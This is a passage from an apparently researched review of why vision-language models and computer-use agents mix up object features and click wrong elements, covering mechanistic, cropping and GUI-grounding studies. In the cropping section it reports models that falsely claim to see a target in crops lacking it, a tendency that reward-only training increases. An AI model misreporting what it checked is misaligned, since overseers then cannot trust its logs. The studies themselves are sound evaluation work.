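Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption so far is "This is an image with a red square and a". In roughly layers 5 to 15, the model matches "red square" to the picture and retrieves the square's position. In layers 18 to 21, some attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) use the square's position to compute the position of the object the caption has not yet described. Heads in layers 21 to 27 then attend to the image tokens at that position and retrieve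 the features "blue" and "circle".

To test the middle step, Assouel and colleagues ran the model on the same picture with the two objects swapped, so the blue circle was on the left. They copied the output of the position heads from that run into the original run. The model then attended to the left side of the original picture, where the red square was, and its answer shifted from "blue" towards "red".

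They tested the last step with pictures of four objects and a sentence such as "In this image, the color of the square is". Attention finds the relevant tokens by comparing a query with a key, a vector computed for each token. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions and used it to swap the position IDs of two objects without moving the objects. In layers 21 to 28, this made the model report the other object's colour 93–99% of the time, but it was much less effective in earlier layers. Because the difference was averaged over many pictures, it carried information about position but little about any particular colour or shape.

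This is the best causal evidence about how a VLM binds features, and the researchers also connected it to errors. They varied how many features the objects in a scene shared. When objects shared many features, position IDs were weaker and accuracy was lower than when they shared few or none. They then took the model's internal vector from just before it described the missing object and replaced it with the average vector for the same position in the scenes with less sharing.

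| Scene | Few or no shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, position ID replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so weak position IDs cause some of the errors. But it also gave the model the missing object's position, which would help with any failure to work out that position, including losing track of which objects the caption had already mentioned.

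The design makes wrong pairings hard to separate from accidental repetitions. The scenes with many shared features contained every possible combination of their colours and shapes, such as all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. If the model paired two of those features wrongly, the result always matched another object in the picture that the caption had already described. The replacement also leaves half of the loss unexplained, as well as the 21% error rate with 16 objects that shared few features. The study covers only one small model from 2024.

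### Can image training improve binding?

If a model learns shortcuts from its training, different training might prevent this. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to read two lists. The first paired colors with shapes, such as "red circle, green triangle", and the second paired each shape with an item. The model then had to say which item went with a color, such as red. It had perfect accuracy on lists of up to eight objects, the most it had seen in training, but averaged 37.2% on longer lists.

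The model had learned to use an object's position in the list, which worked only for lists of familiar length. Buzeta and colleagues then trained it on pictures of the objects, where position didn't indicate the answer, and then on a mixture of pictures and text. Accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%, and the model now relied mainly on matching content. Longer inputs don't fully explain the gain, since padding the text lists with meaningless tokens raised accuracy only to 57.5%.

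Full-sized models showed a similar but uneven pattern. On a comparable text task, accuracy rose from 48.2% for Qwen3 to 63.5% for its vision-language version, but only from 30.6% to 30.8% for Qwen2. Training on images can evidently improve how a model binds items in text. The study did not test whether it also reduces binding errors in images.

Image training made this model rely less on an item's position in a list, while Qwen2-VL uses an object's location in the image to find it. The two findings are consistent because these are different kinds of position. List position is unreliable when the list changes length, but a location in an image identifies an object regardless of how many others there are.

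### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true at once, because they describe different stages. Training affects what a model learns to represent and use. The encoder limits what reaches the language model, which then has to find the right object among those it receives. Interference may explain why the position IDs weaken. To find the caption's "red square" in the picture, the model matches the square's features to the image, and if there are other squares and other red things, the match may spread over several places. Assouel and colleagues leave the cause open, but their results fit this account.

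The explanations conflict on two points. The first is whether the pairing of features with objects is absent or is present but unused. The evidence favours "unused" for sharp pictures of simple objects, but not for coarse or crowded ones. The second is whether interference is an unavoidable result of reusing features, as the capacity-limit argument implies, or something that training can largely remove. Savietto and colleagues infer a fundamental constraint on current VLMs because their three models behave alike. Three small models are weak evidence for that, given that frontier models now find a red T among 32 letters almost every time. The frontier models may still face the same constraint but get around it by examining letters one at a time.

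The explanations also differ in which change should help most.

| Main cause | Change that should help most |
|---|---|
| Training shortcuts | Training examples that differ only in their pairings |
| Lost information | Sharper images or more visual tokens |
| Interference | Fewer similar objects in view |
| Faulty position IDs | Telling the model where to look |

Many practical remedies make several of these changes at once. For example, cropping an image to one object can give that object more tokens, remove its neighbours and indicate which part of the image is relevant. If cropping reduces errors, that alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

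### Do people and models fail for the same reason?

Both people and models make more errors when objects share features, and both sometimes report combinations of features that aren't there. This supports the idea that they face a similar problem. It is weaker evidence that they solve it in the same way or fail for the same reason, because blurred vision, guessing and a bias toward answering "yes" can all produce similar errors.

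Location is a more informative parallel because there is evidence from disrupting it in both humans and models. R.M., the patient with damage to both parietal lobes, could not judge where things were and often gave one letter the colour of another. Swapping position IDs in Qwen2-VL also made it report the wrong object's colour. But brain damage is much less precise than changing one set of vectors, and R.M. had lost more than the ability to tag objects with a location.

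Other errors seem to have different causes in people and models. In Treisman and Gelade's account, knowledge of the world protects people from some false combinations, such as a blue sun. But CLIP's knowledge that eggplants are purple leads it to call a lemon purple when both are in the image. People also make many of their errors because a display disappears too soon, whereas a model has access to the same visual tokens the whole time it generates text.

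Savietto and colleagues say that VLMs lack serial attention and must handle all the objects in a single pass. That is true of the image encoder but less true of the whole model, which makes a new pass for every token it generates. In Assouel and colleagues' experiments, the retrieval heads attended mainly to the object the model was about to describe. Writing a description can therefore work somewhat like moving attention from object to object, although the model encodes the whole picture before it starts writing.

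## Examining one object at a time as a remedy

If people avoid binding errors by attending to one object at a time, a model that does the same should avoid them too. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this prediction by training small open models to point to each object before answering. They first looked for signs that the models' usual image processing causes interference.

### Overlapping codes and attention to distractors

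Researchers showed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of a single letter, covering every combination of four letters, four colours and 81 positions. For each of the 16 combinations of letter and colour, they averaged the model's vectors for the patch containing the letter, then measured how similar the averages were to one another. In a compositional code, a red L should be fairly similar to a red T and a green L, but not to a green T. In a conjunctive code, it should be similar only to itself. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

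A purely compositional code would also give a result of about 0.63, so that figure doesn't show that the code is partly conjunctive. The two ideal patterns are alike because every combination matches itself in both. Their correlation with each other is 0.63 if sharing one feature counts as a similarity of one half and the comparison includes each combination with itself. The compositional pattern also fitted better in LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma 3 (0.62 against 0.46). However, averaging over 81 positions removes most of the information about location, so this test can't show whether the models also tag objects with their places.

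Next, the researchers measured attention in pictures of 50 letters. One letter was the target, and about a third of the others shared its colour, a third its shape and a third neither. Qwen2.5-VL attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Haputhanthri and colleagues take this as evidence of interference, but it could also be efficient search of the kind Guided Search describes in people. Attending to similar distractors does harm only if the model then mixes up their features, which this measurement doesn't test.

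### Search heads in a model that points

Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point at objects, counts them by writing the coordinates of each one before giving the total. Its training specified the coordinates but not where the model should attend internally. Haputhanthri and colleagues compared each written point with the centre of the model's attention at that moment and found the closest match in layer 19.

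To test whether the attention determines the coordinates, the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another. This made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and the effect was again strongest in layer 19. The effect came from a small set of attention heads, which they call search heads. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads, and its accuracy dropped substantially when they blocked even a few of them from attending to the image, but not when they blocked randomly chosen heads.

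The swaps also showed how Molmo tracks its progress when it would normally point to eight objects in order. If it receives the attention pattern for object 6 when it reaches object 3, it points to 6 and continues with 7, so it never counts 3, 4 and 5. If it receives the pattern for object 3 when it reaches object 6, it points to 3 again, then returns to 6 and continues. The model therefore seems to record how far it has got rather than which objects it has visited, so one slip can make it skip several objects and never return to them. Training Qwen2.5-VL to point in random order made it more robust to such swaps but no more accurate.

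### Training models to point

For the main comparison, Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL in two ways. The direct-answer model received a short prompt such as "blue H" and learned to reply only true or false. The pointing model learned to write each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, and to stop as soon as it found the target. One of its training answers, for a blue H among Hs and Fs, contained these steps before the final "True":

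| Step | x | y | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 83.2 | F | blue |
| 2 | 5.1 | 27.7 | F | blue |
| 3 | 8.6 | 46.9 | F | blue |
| 4 | 8.6 | 93.4 | F | blue |
| 5 | 9.0 | 70.7 | F | blue |
| 6 | 9.4 | 58.6 | F | blue |
| 7 | 16.4 | 20.3 | H | blue |

Both models trained on 2,000 pictures, each showing 50 letters with one target or none. The test used ten combinations of colour and shape that had never been targets in training, and each picture contained between 1 and 50 copies of the target. Both models were nearly perfect with one target, but only the pointing model still did well with more. Extra targets should make the search easier, so the direct-answer model had evidently learned a shortcut, perhaps to look for a single letter unlike the rest.

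But the test is also easy for a model that points. If it examines n letters in random order and k of them are targets, it reaches the first target after (n + 1)/(k + 1) letters on average. With 50 letters, that is 25.5 letters for one target, 4.6 for ten and 1 for fifty. The listed test conditions also all included at least one target, so a model that misdescribed a grey T as the grey L it was looking for would stop, answer "True" and be right. Because illusory conjunctions could go unnoticed in this way, the search scores can't support the paper's conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors.

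In the counting task, the models were trained on pictures of up to 10 objects and tested on pictures of 11 to 15. The variety of colours and shapes also differed between training and testing. The pointing model generalised well, while the direct-answer model's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts. Some of this gap has little to do with vision, because none of the direct-answer model's training answers were above 10. The pointing model numbers the objects as it goes, and its last number is the total.

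Variations on the pointing format provide stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the coordinates with dots, put each description before its coordinates, or replaced the whole list with a row of dots. None of these worked as well as giving the coordinates first and the description straight after, so the benefit doesn't come just from writing more text before answering. This result fits the finding by Assouel and colleagues that models use an object's position to retrieve its features, since writing the position first gives the model a location to retrieve them from. Training was also essential, as Qwen2.5-VL counted very poorly when given the same pointing instructions before fine-tuning.

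On photographs, the pointing model again generalised better to larger counts, but both models struggled even with counts they had trained on. The largest model in the study had only 12 billion parameters. The method also needs training examples that give the location of every object. Haputhanthri and colleagues generated these with a program and acknowledge that doing so is unlikely to be practical for a wide range of tasks.

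### Objects that a list cannot separate

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* that models can work step by step in text but not in vision. If so, listing objects should help only when words can pick out each one. The team compared people with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three tasks: finding the odd one out among six geometric figures, counting up to eight shapes, and telling rotated letters from mirror images. The models were least accurate where people were slowest, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.97. By itself, this is weak evidence for their argument, because any source of difficulty could slow people down and make models less accurate.

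A better test is to let models work serially. Budny and colleagues tried reasoning models, and OpenAI's o3 with tools for cropping and rotating images. The table shows accuracy at counting eight shapes.

| Shapes | People | Models without reasoning | Reasoning models | o3 with image tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, different colours | 93.8% | 75.0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Separate, same colour | 96.9% | 58.5% | 79.2% | 100% |
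| Overlapping, different colours | 73.9% | 14.5% | 29.3% | 28.0% |
| Overlapping, same colour | 73.5% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Reasoning in text worked best when each shape had its own colour, which gave the model a way to refer to it. Cropping worked when a rectangle could isolate each shape. Neither came close to human accuracy when the shapes overlapped, but overlapping shapes also test whether a model can separate objects, which it has to do before it can pair features with them. The results for o3 come from only 50 pictures per condition, and the column for reasoning models averages o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Some of the apparent benefit of cropping may therefore reflect o3 being better at counting than the other two.

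### Drawing lines on the image

Changing the image instead takes less compute. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four rows, and for most tasks told the model to scan them in order. The table shows results without and with the lines.

| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction search, 2D scenes (score from 0 to 1) | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
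| Counting, 2D scenes | 12.0% → 38.8% | 5.8% → 40.8% |
| Counting, photographs | 29.8% → 35.7% | 18.9% → 17.3% |
| Description, 2D scenes (error score) | 1.94 → 1.62 | 8.12 → 7.39 |
| Spatial relations, 2D scenes | 43.0% → 52.5% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| Spatial relations, photographs | 69.4% → 77.4% | 80.1% → 77.0% |

Description tests binding most directly, because the model has to give the colour and shape of every object. The error score on this task fell by only 16% for GPT-4o and 9% for Qwen2.5-VL, and it rose for Meta's Llama 4. The much larger gains in counting may come mostly from the row numbers, which probably help the model keep track of what it has counted. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o counted correctly 17% of the time on plain images, 19% with unnumbered lines and 32% with numbered ones. Search improved almost as much with unnumbered lines as with numbered ones, so the lines themselves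 seem to help a model find things.

Without lines drawn on the image, telling GPT-4o to think step by step worked less well on all four tasks. In another test, GPT-4o was asked to divide a plain image into four imaginary rows and list the objects in each, and it made more mistakes than when the lines were visible. Telling a model to scan in order evidently doesn't ensure that it does.

### Cropping and zooming while reasoning

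Some newer models can zoom in on part of an image while they reason. According to InfoQ (2026), Gemini 3 Flash writes code to crop, enlarge and annotate images, and Google reports that this improves accuracy by 5–10% on most vision benchmarks. Cropping resembles human serial attention more closely than listing does, because the model receives new visual tokens for one region, though some of the gain may come from enlarging small details.

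Selecting a region can help even when there are no colours to bind. In a test by Michalkiewicz and colleagues that used only black shapes, a probe that learned which region to read scored about 35 points higher than probes that read a single vector for the whole image. In their coloured scenes, the whole-image vectors varied 7 to 15 times as much when irrelevant objects changed as when the target did. For the selective probe, the ratio was about 0.3. Looking at one region therefore reduces many kinds of interference, including wrong pairings.

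Several studies from 2026 found that models often crop an image without using what the crop shows. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on five benchmarks of fine visual detail. Cropping changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +21.3 percentage points compared with answering directly. They then replaced every crop a model requested with one from elsewhere in the same picture. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, DeepEyes's accuracy barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.8%. Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, partly because it kept requesting new crops until it reached its limit.

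Wang and colleagues also sorted four models' attempts by whether the crops affected the answer and whether the model stopped at a sensible point. Between 8% and 45% of attempts met both conditions, depending on the model. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 21% did, and these attempts accounted for essentially all of its 6.9-point gain from cropping.

A model can also misreport what a crop contains. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's first crop with one that either did or did not contain the target. DeepEyes reported seeing the target in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it. CodeV, another open model, failed to acknowledge the target in 87.9% of the crops that contained it. A log in which an agent zooms in and confirms the target is therefore poor evidence that the agent checked.

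Zhao and colleagues suggest that training causes this. It rewards correct final answers, and the models can answer many training questions without zooming, so it does little to teach them to read the crop. When the researchers repeated DeepEyes' training, its false reports rose from 51.7% to 100%, while its accuracy without cropping rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They then trained a model on questions that it answered better when given the right crop. In 94.5% of the replaced crops, this model judged correctly whether the target was present, and its accuracy on V* was 90.1%, up from 78.5% before this training. When it chose its own crops, however, it still reported the target in 18.2% of the crops that missed it.

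In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that over 70% of the change in accuracy from this kind of training also appeared when the model couldn't crop. Of 99 questions that one model still got wrong after cropping, it had cropped the wrong place in 52 and cropped the right place but misused what was there in 37. Cropping can't fix a binding error that occurs while the model is choosing where to crop, because to zoom in on the cup on the metal tray, the model must already know which cup that is.

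These tests used open models, and Wang and colleagues note that researchers can't replace the crops in closed ones. The best commercial models may use their crops much better.

### Relations between listed objects

An agent can work out some relations from a list of objects with coordinates. On the accounting page, if one "Pay" button is level with "Acme" and the other is lower, the agent can match "Acme" to its button by comparing vertical coordinates. But coordinates alone don't show whether a cup is on a tray or behind it, or which of two people is pushing the other. Cropping to each object separately can remove the evidence for these relations, so the model needs a view that includes both objects.

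Checking every pair is rarely practical, since 50 objects form 1,225 pairs. The model has to select the pairs that matter for the task. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested no relational task, so the closest evidence comes from the other two studies. The lines used by Izadi and colleagues improved GPT-4o's answers about spatial relations by 8 to 10 points in 2D scenes and photographs. In Budny and colleagues' geometry task, the odd figure had the same parts as the others in a different arrangement. Reasoning models found it 76% of the time, compared with 67% for models without reasoning and 78% for people. This result is encouraging, but a model can spot an unusual arrangement without working out which object has which role.

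### The cost of looking at everything

Listing objects also takes time, and an agent may have to do it before every action. If the target is absent from a scene of 50 objects, a model has to describe all 50 to be sure. A longer list is also more likely to contain an error. If each description has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole list of 50 has only about a 60% chance of being right.

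There are ways to reduce the number of tokens needed to examine objects one at a time. Ai2's *MolmoPoint* (2026) introduces a pointing method that doesn't require the model to write coordinates as text. Strong models may not need a full list either. In Wick's letter searches, GPT-5.5 used only about five extra tokens per letter, too few to write out coordinates, a shape and a colour for each. An agent could also list only the plausible candidates, much as people ignore items of the wrong colour. To pay Acme, it would need to locate the supplier names and the "Pay" buttons, but not the other elements on the page.

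## Computer-use agents that click the wrong element

Before each click, a computer-use agent has to search the screen for one control among dozens, many of which may look alike, much as people and models searched the letter displays. Researchers call this step GUI grounding, which means finding the screen location of the interface element that an instruction refers to. Most studies of GUI grounding test small open models on single clicks, and they rarely separate binding errors from errors in perceiving the elements or placing the click.

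### From an instruction to a click

In some agents, the model that plans the task also generates the coordinates of each click. In others, the planner writes an instruction such as "click the Submit button", and a separate grounding model locates the button. Tests usually count a click as correct if it falls inside a box drawn around the target.

Small targets are a problem before any question of binding arises. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGround*, measure a target's size by the number of visual tokens it spans:

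$$\sigma=\frac{s\,k}{\pi}$$

Here s is the target's shorter side in pixels, k is the scale at which the model receives the screenshot, and π is the width in pixels of the square that one token covers (32 in Qwen3-VL). A 24-pixel icon therefore spans three quarters of a token at full size and less than half a token at half size. Accuracy rises steeply until a target spans about three tokens, and much more slowly after that.

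Zooming in makes a target larger but can cut off the context that identifies it. An empty spreadsheet cell, for example, can be identified only by its row and column headers. AdaGround therefore has the model find the two headers separately, then combines their positions to locate the cell, so the model no longer has to bind the cell to its headers by sight.

The same need for binding arises whenever a control's own appearance isn't enough to identify it. An agent has to match a blank text box to a nearby label, a "Delete" button to its row, and a "Save" button to its window when two are open. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent entering a formula in a table's "Total Hours" column instead of "Total Earned".

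### Instructions that name a neighbour

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, tested how much grounding models depend on the instruction naming the target. They took 390 steps from saved copies of real web pages and wrote two instructions for each. The direct one named the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". For the relational one, a program found the nearest other interactive element and named only that element, giving the target's direction from it, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". They repeated the test with the pages at 70% zoom.

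| Model | Direct | Relational | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 29.6% |

UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL with extensive further training on interfaces, and GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 with added reinforcement learning that rewards correct clicks. UI-TARS-1.5 is more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL on direct instructions but less accurate on relational ones, while GTA1 is much more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5 on relational instructions. This suggests that a model can learn to match names to controls without learning how the controls are arranged. However, the evidence comes from only three related models, whose training differed in more than one way.

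Some individual failures fit this interpretation. Asked to click the "First Name" text box, one model clicked the words "First Name" instead of the box beneath them. Asked for the link to the left of "Side effects", another correctly wrote that this was "Interactions", then clicked a link on the right, so the error arose in converting its written answer into coordinates. Reasoning in text before clicking reduced UI-TARS-1.5's accuracy gap between direct and relational instructions from 63 points to 49, but it made GTA1 less accurate on both kinds of instruction.

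The drop of 27 to 56 points does not isolate binding errors, because a relational instruction adds a relation and also removes the target's name. The model has to find the landmark, look in the right direction and recognise an unnamed element of the right type. The wording can also be ambiguous. If several buttons in a column are above "Email", the reader has to guess that the nearest one is meant. The researchers checked the instructions by hand for ambiguity, but the study has no human score to show how clear they were. It also describes types of failure without counting them.

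Wang and colleagues conclude from the zoom results that the models had memorised where elements tend to be. A simpler explanation is that the targets were smaller, since at 70% zoom each element has 49% of its original area.

### Opposite instructions for the same screen

A better test of relations keeps the screen and the landmark the same and reverses the relation. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) contains 497 such pairs of instructions. For example, one instruction might specify the icon to the right of a landmark and the other the icon to its left. A model that selects the same element both times can get only one of the two right. The test covers seven relations. Of its 994 instructions, 704 use artificial screens and 290 use real desktop screenshots.

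The best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked the right element 31.3% of the time. GPT-5 scored 26.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 23.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 22.2%, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B 22.0%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 7.3%. People scored 96.9% on a subset, but their task was easier because they only chose between two boxes already drawn on the screen.

Judging by where the clicks went, these scores overstate the models' failure to understand relations. The next table pools the clicks from all 19 models. "Other candidate" means the element that would be correct under the opposite instruction. A few answers contained no usable coordinates.

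| Relation | Right element | Other candidate | Elsewhere | Right, among clicks on either candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First / second in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82% |
| Above / below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90% |
| Left / right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90% |
| Nearest / farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89% |
| Same row / same column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 73% |
| Visible / partly hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55% |
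| Inside / outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 55% |

Only about 3% of all answers landed on the wrong one of the two candidates. On the 185 instructions that people had checked, Claude Opus 4.7 clicked one of the two candidates 62 times, and 60 of those clicks were right, a rate as good as the human score. Jahin and Parvez conclude that the models mostly fail to locate the candidates, but usually get the relation right when they locate them.

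This is good evidence that strong models rarely swap left and right, but it doesn't show that they avoid other binding errors. The clicks that hit a candidate probably come from the easier screens, and "elsewhere" includes the landmark. Clicks on or close to the landmark made up 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's. A model that clicks "Save" when asked for the button to the right of "Save" may have found the landmark and given it the target's role, which would be a relational binding error, or it may just be clicking the word it was given.

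Jahin and Parvez also report that each model clicked in nearly the same place for opposite instructions in about a quarter of its failed pairs, as if it had ignored the relation. But they counted two clicks as nearly the same if they were closer than 10% of the screen's shorter side, or 108 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen. On a screen of that size, the two candidates would be less than about 90 pixels apart in a quarter of the pairs. A model could therefore respond correctly to the change of relation and still appear to have ignored it.

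For "inside / outside" and "visible / partly hidden", the models chose between candidates no better than chance. These results are the closest to a failure of relational binding, but they come entirely from artificial screens and are averages over many weak models.

Clicks on real screenshots were even less accurate, with 96% missing both candidates. The typical target covered 0.05% of the image, or about 32 × 32 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen, the size of a single Qwen3-VL token. The scores probably understate how well the models can click in practice. In Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *GUI vs. CLI*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% of 440 desktop tasks using only the screen, mouse and keyboard. That would be unlikely if it missed two thirds of its targets, although an agent can use keyboard shortcuts and try again after a miss.

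### Why numbered marks help

In another experiment, Jahin and Parvez drew a numbered mark on each of the two candidates and asked for a number instead of coordinates.

| Model | Unmarked screen | Marked screen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

The marks remove the need to search the screen and produce accurate coordinates. They also leave only two options, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 clearly used the relation to choose between the marks. The two small open models barely beat guessing, so most of their gain came from having fewer options. On list positions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 81% without marks to about 49% with them, which suggests it was choosing numbers roughly at random. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40%, below chance, so it may have had trouble with the marks or the answer format.

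A model therefore doesn't learn any relation from marks. Whoever placed these marks already knew the right answer and the main alternative to it. A real agent would need a program to mark every control on the page, and the model would then have to choose among dozens of numbers. In a table of identical buttons, it would still have to work out which number belongs to which row.

Two other interventions also produced no statistically significant gain in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy. Asking the model to work through the relation step by step raised accuracy by 0.5 points, and steering its internal vectors towards those from successful trials raised it by 1.5 points.

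### Where wrong clicks land

A mistaken click on empty background usually does nothing, but a click on the wrong button carries out that button's command. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CONCLICK*, measured how often each error happens. They collected 161,640 clicks on five datasets from ten open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and used a program to detect the interface elements in each screenshot.

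About 74% to 88% of wrong clicks landed on another element, depending on the dataset. Random clicks would have done so only about 23% to 39% of the time. Bad labels don't explain the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 500 of these clicks and rated the labelled target as the only element that fitted the instruction in 94% of them.

The study also separated clicks near the target from those farther away, and most clicks on other elements were in the far group. This doesn't rule out poor aim, because "far" depends on the target's size. For a 24-pixel icon, a click counts as far from 36 pixels to either side of the icon's centre. In a dense toolbar, a small error in the coordinates can therefore put the click on an icon that counts as far away.

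Different models often chose the same distractor. For 55% to 79% of the instructions that at least two models got wrong, two or more models clicked the same wrong element. For 13% to 28% of those that at least five got wrong, five or more did. Some overlap is likely because the models are related; the sample includes both UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1, for example. But random errors in aim would rarely lead five models to the same wrong button, so something about these screens must make models favor certain distractors. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence of a correct click than it would be if their errors were independent.

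An attractive distractor need not involve binding. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the user wants to review an invoice and the agent clicks "Pay now" instead of "Review details". Each label is printed on its own button, so the agent doesn't have to work out which label goes with which button. An agent that clicks "Pay now" has misunderstood the instruction or the labels. Zhang and colleagues don't record how many distractors were like this one and how many were the right type of control in the wrong row.

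### Training a model to reject the distractor

Ordinary training teaches a grounding model to produce the target's coordinates but never shows it the element it is likely to click by mistake. To train a model to compare the two, Zhang and colleagues collected 4,292 screenshots in which two models had clicked the same wrong element and a third had confirmed the mistake, and combined them with an equal number of ordinary examples.

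During training, each region of the screen gets a score S based on how much attention the model pays to the visual tokens in it. Two losses compare these scores:

$$L_{\text{list}}=-\log\frac{e^{S_{\text{target}}}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}},\qquad L_{\text{pair}}=\log\left(1+e^{\,0.3+S_{\text{distractor}}-S_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

The sum covers the target, the known distractor and up to three other regions that currently score highly. The first loss falls as the target's score rises above the others. The second compares the target only with the known distractor, and the 0.3 means that a narrow lead is still penalized. If the target and distractor are the only candidates and have equal scores, the losses are 0.69 and 0.85. If the target leads by 0.5, they fall to 0.47 and 0.60. This method deliberately trains on wrong screen regions that closely resemble the target, whereas CLIP's training rarely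 includes a wrong caption that closely resembles the right one.

The re-checking step, ReClick, works after training. The model first clicks on the full screenshot. It then enlarges the area around that click, along with the two highest-scoring of four large regions of the screen, and clicks once in each, which gives four candidate clicks in total. ReClick scores each candidate by the probability the model assigns to those coordinates in the other views and by how close it is to the other candidates, then picks the one with the best combined score.

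| Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | MMBench-GUI L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 63.3% | 83.7% |
| After contrastive training | 66.0% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| With ReClick as well | 72.4% | 71.8% | 87.3% |

Much of the gain from training is unrelated to distractors. Accuracy rose by an average of 6.9 points across the three tests. Training on the same number of random examples, without the contrastive losses, gave 3.4 of those points. Choosing harder examples added 1.3, and the contrastive losses added 2.2.

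The training also helped less with clicks on the wrong element than with other misses. Wrong-element clicks fell from 25.9% to 22.5% of all answers, while other misses fell by about half, from 6.8% to 3.3%. As a result, wrong-element clicks made up 87% of the remaining misses, compared with 79% before training.

ReClick's benefit came from checking regions beyond the first click. When it re-examined only the area around that click, average accuracy was 74.1%, no better than without re-checking. Including the two other regions raised it to 77.1%. A close-up of the wrong button doesn't reveal the mistake, so the model needs to compare that button with the other candidates.

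### Wrong clicks in longer tasks

Tests of single clicks don't show how often wrong clicks ruin a task. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on specialist software for materials science, and the best of seven models completed only 25% of the tasks that relied on the graphical interface. The researchers found at least one grounding error in about 30% of the graphical-software runs by one model, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8. The agent recovered in half of those runs. In one run, it repeatedly clicked the wrong toolbar icon and opened 19 data windows without arranging the two spectra it was supposed to compare.

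Clicking errors derailed about 15% of runs, if the inspected ones were typical. The model failed 76% of these tasks, so wrong clicks would account for roughly a fifth of its failures. Many of the errors involved toolbar icons that look alike, which suggests trouble recognising unfamiliar icons. Lack of knowledge about the software also mattered. When Wu and colleagues removed their hints about how to use one program, the model's success rate in that program fell from 25% to 5%.

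Zhou and colleagues also found that clicking errors explain only some failures. They classified 80 failed runs by GPT-5.4, the best screen-only agent in their test, which completed 59.1% of the tasks. In 61.3% of the failures, the main cause was an error in carrying out the workflow, such as doing steps in the wrong order. In the other 38.7%, the agent could not find the right menu or control.

Choi and colleagues distinguish between misreading the screen and aiming at the right target but missing. For GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, a set of everyday desktop tasks, an automated judge found misreading in 73.1% of cases and missed targets in 27.5%; a case could have several labels. On web tasks, which have many small click targets, missing the target was the most common problem, at 70.0%. These figures don't isolate binding errors either, because misreading the screen included both the formula in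 the wrong column and believing that a closed menu was open.

Large models do much better on general benchmarks than the relational tests might suggest. For OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, Wu and colleagues cite success rates of 41.6% to 72.1% for the models they tested or similar ones. An agent that couldn't correct its mistakes would have to get each step right more than 98% of the time to complete 72% of tasks that need 20 correct steps. For ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests single clicks in professional software on high-resolution screens, *GUI-Perturbed* cites a best score of 80.5% as of April 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since these figures appeared, so the best current scores are probably higher.

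Models that score high on these benchmarks can still fail at relational instructions. UI-TARS-1.5 scored 89.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, an easier test of single clicks, but only 35.0% on relational instructions. The studies described here did not test the newest frontier models on relational instructions. GUI-Perturbed covered only three small open models, and the strongest model in GUI-Primitives, Claude Opus 4.7, was tested in May 2026.

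### How many of these are binding errors?

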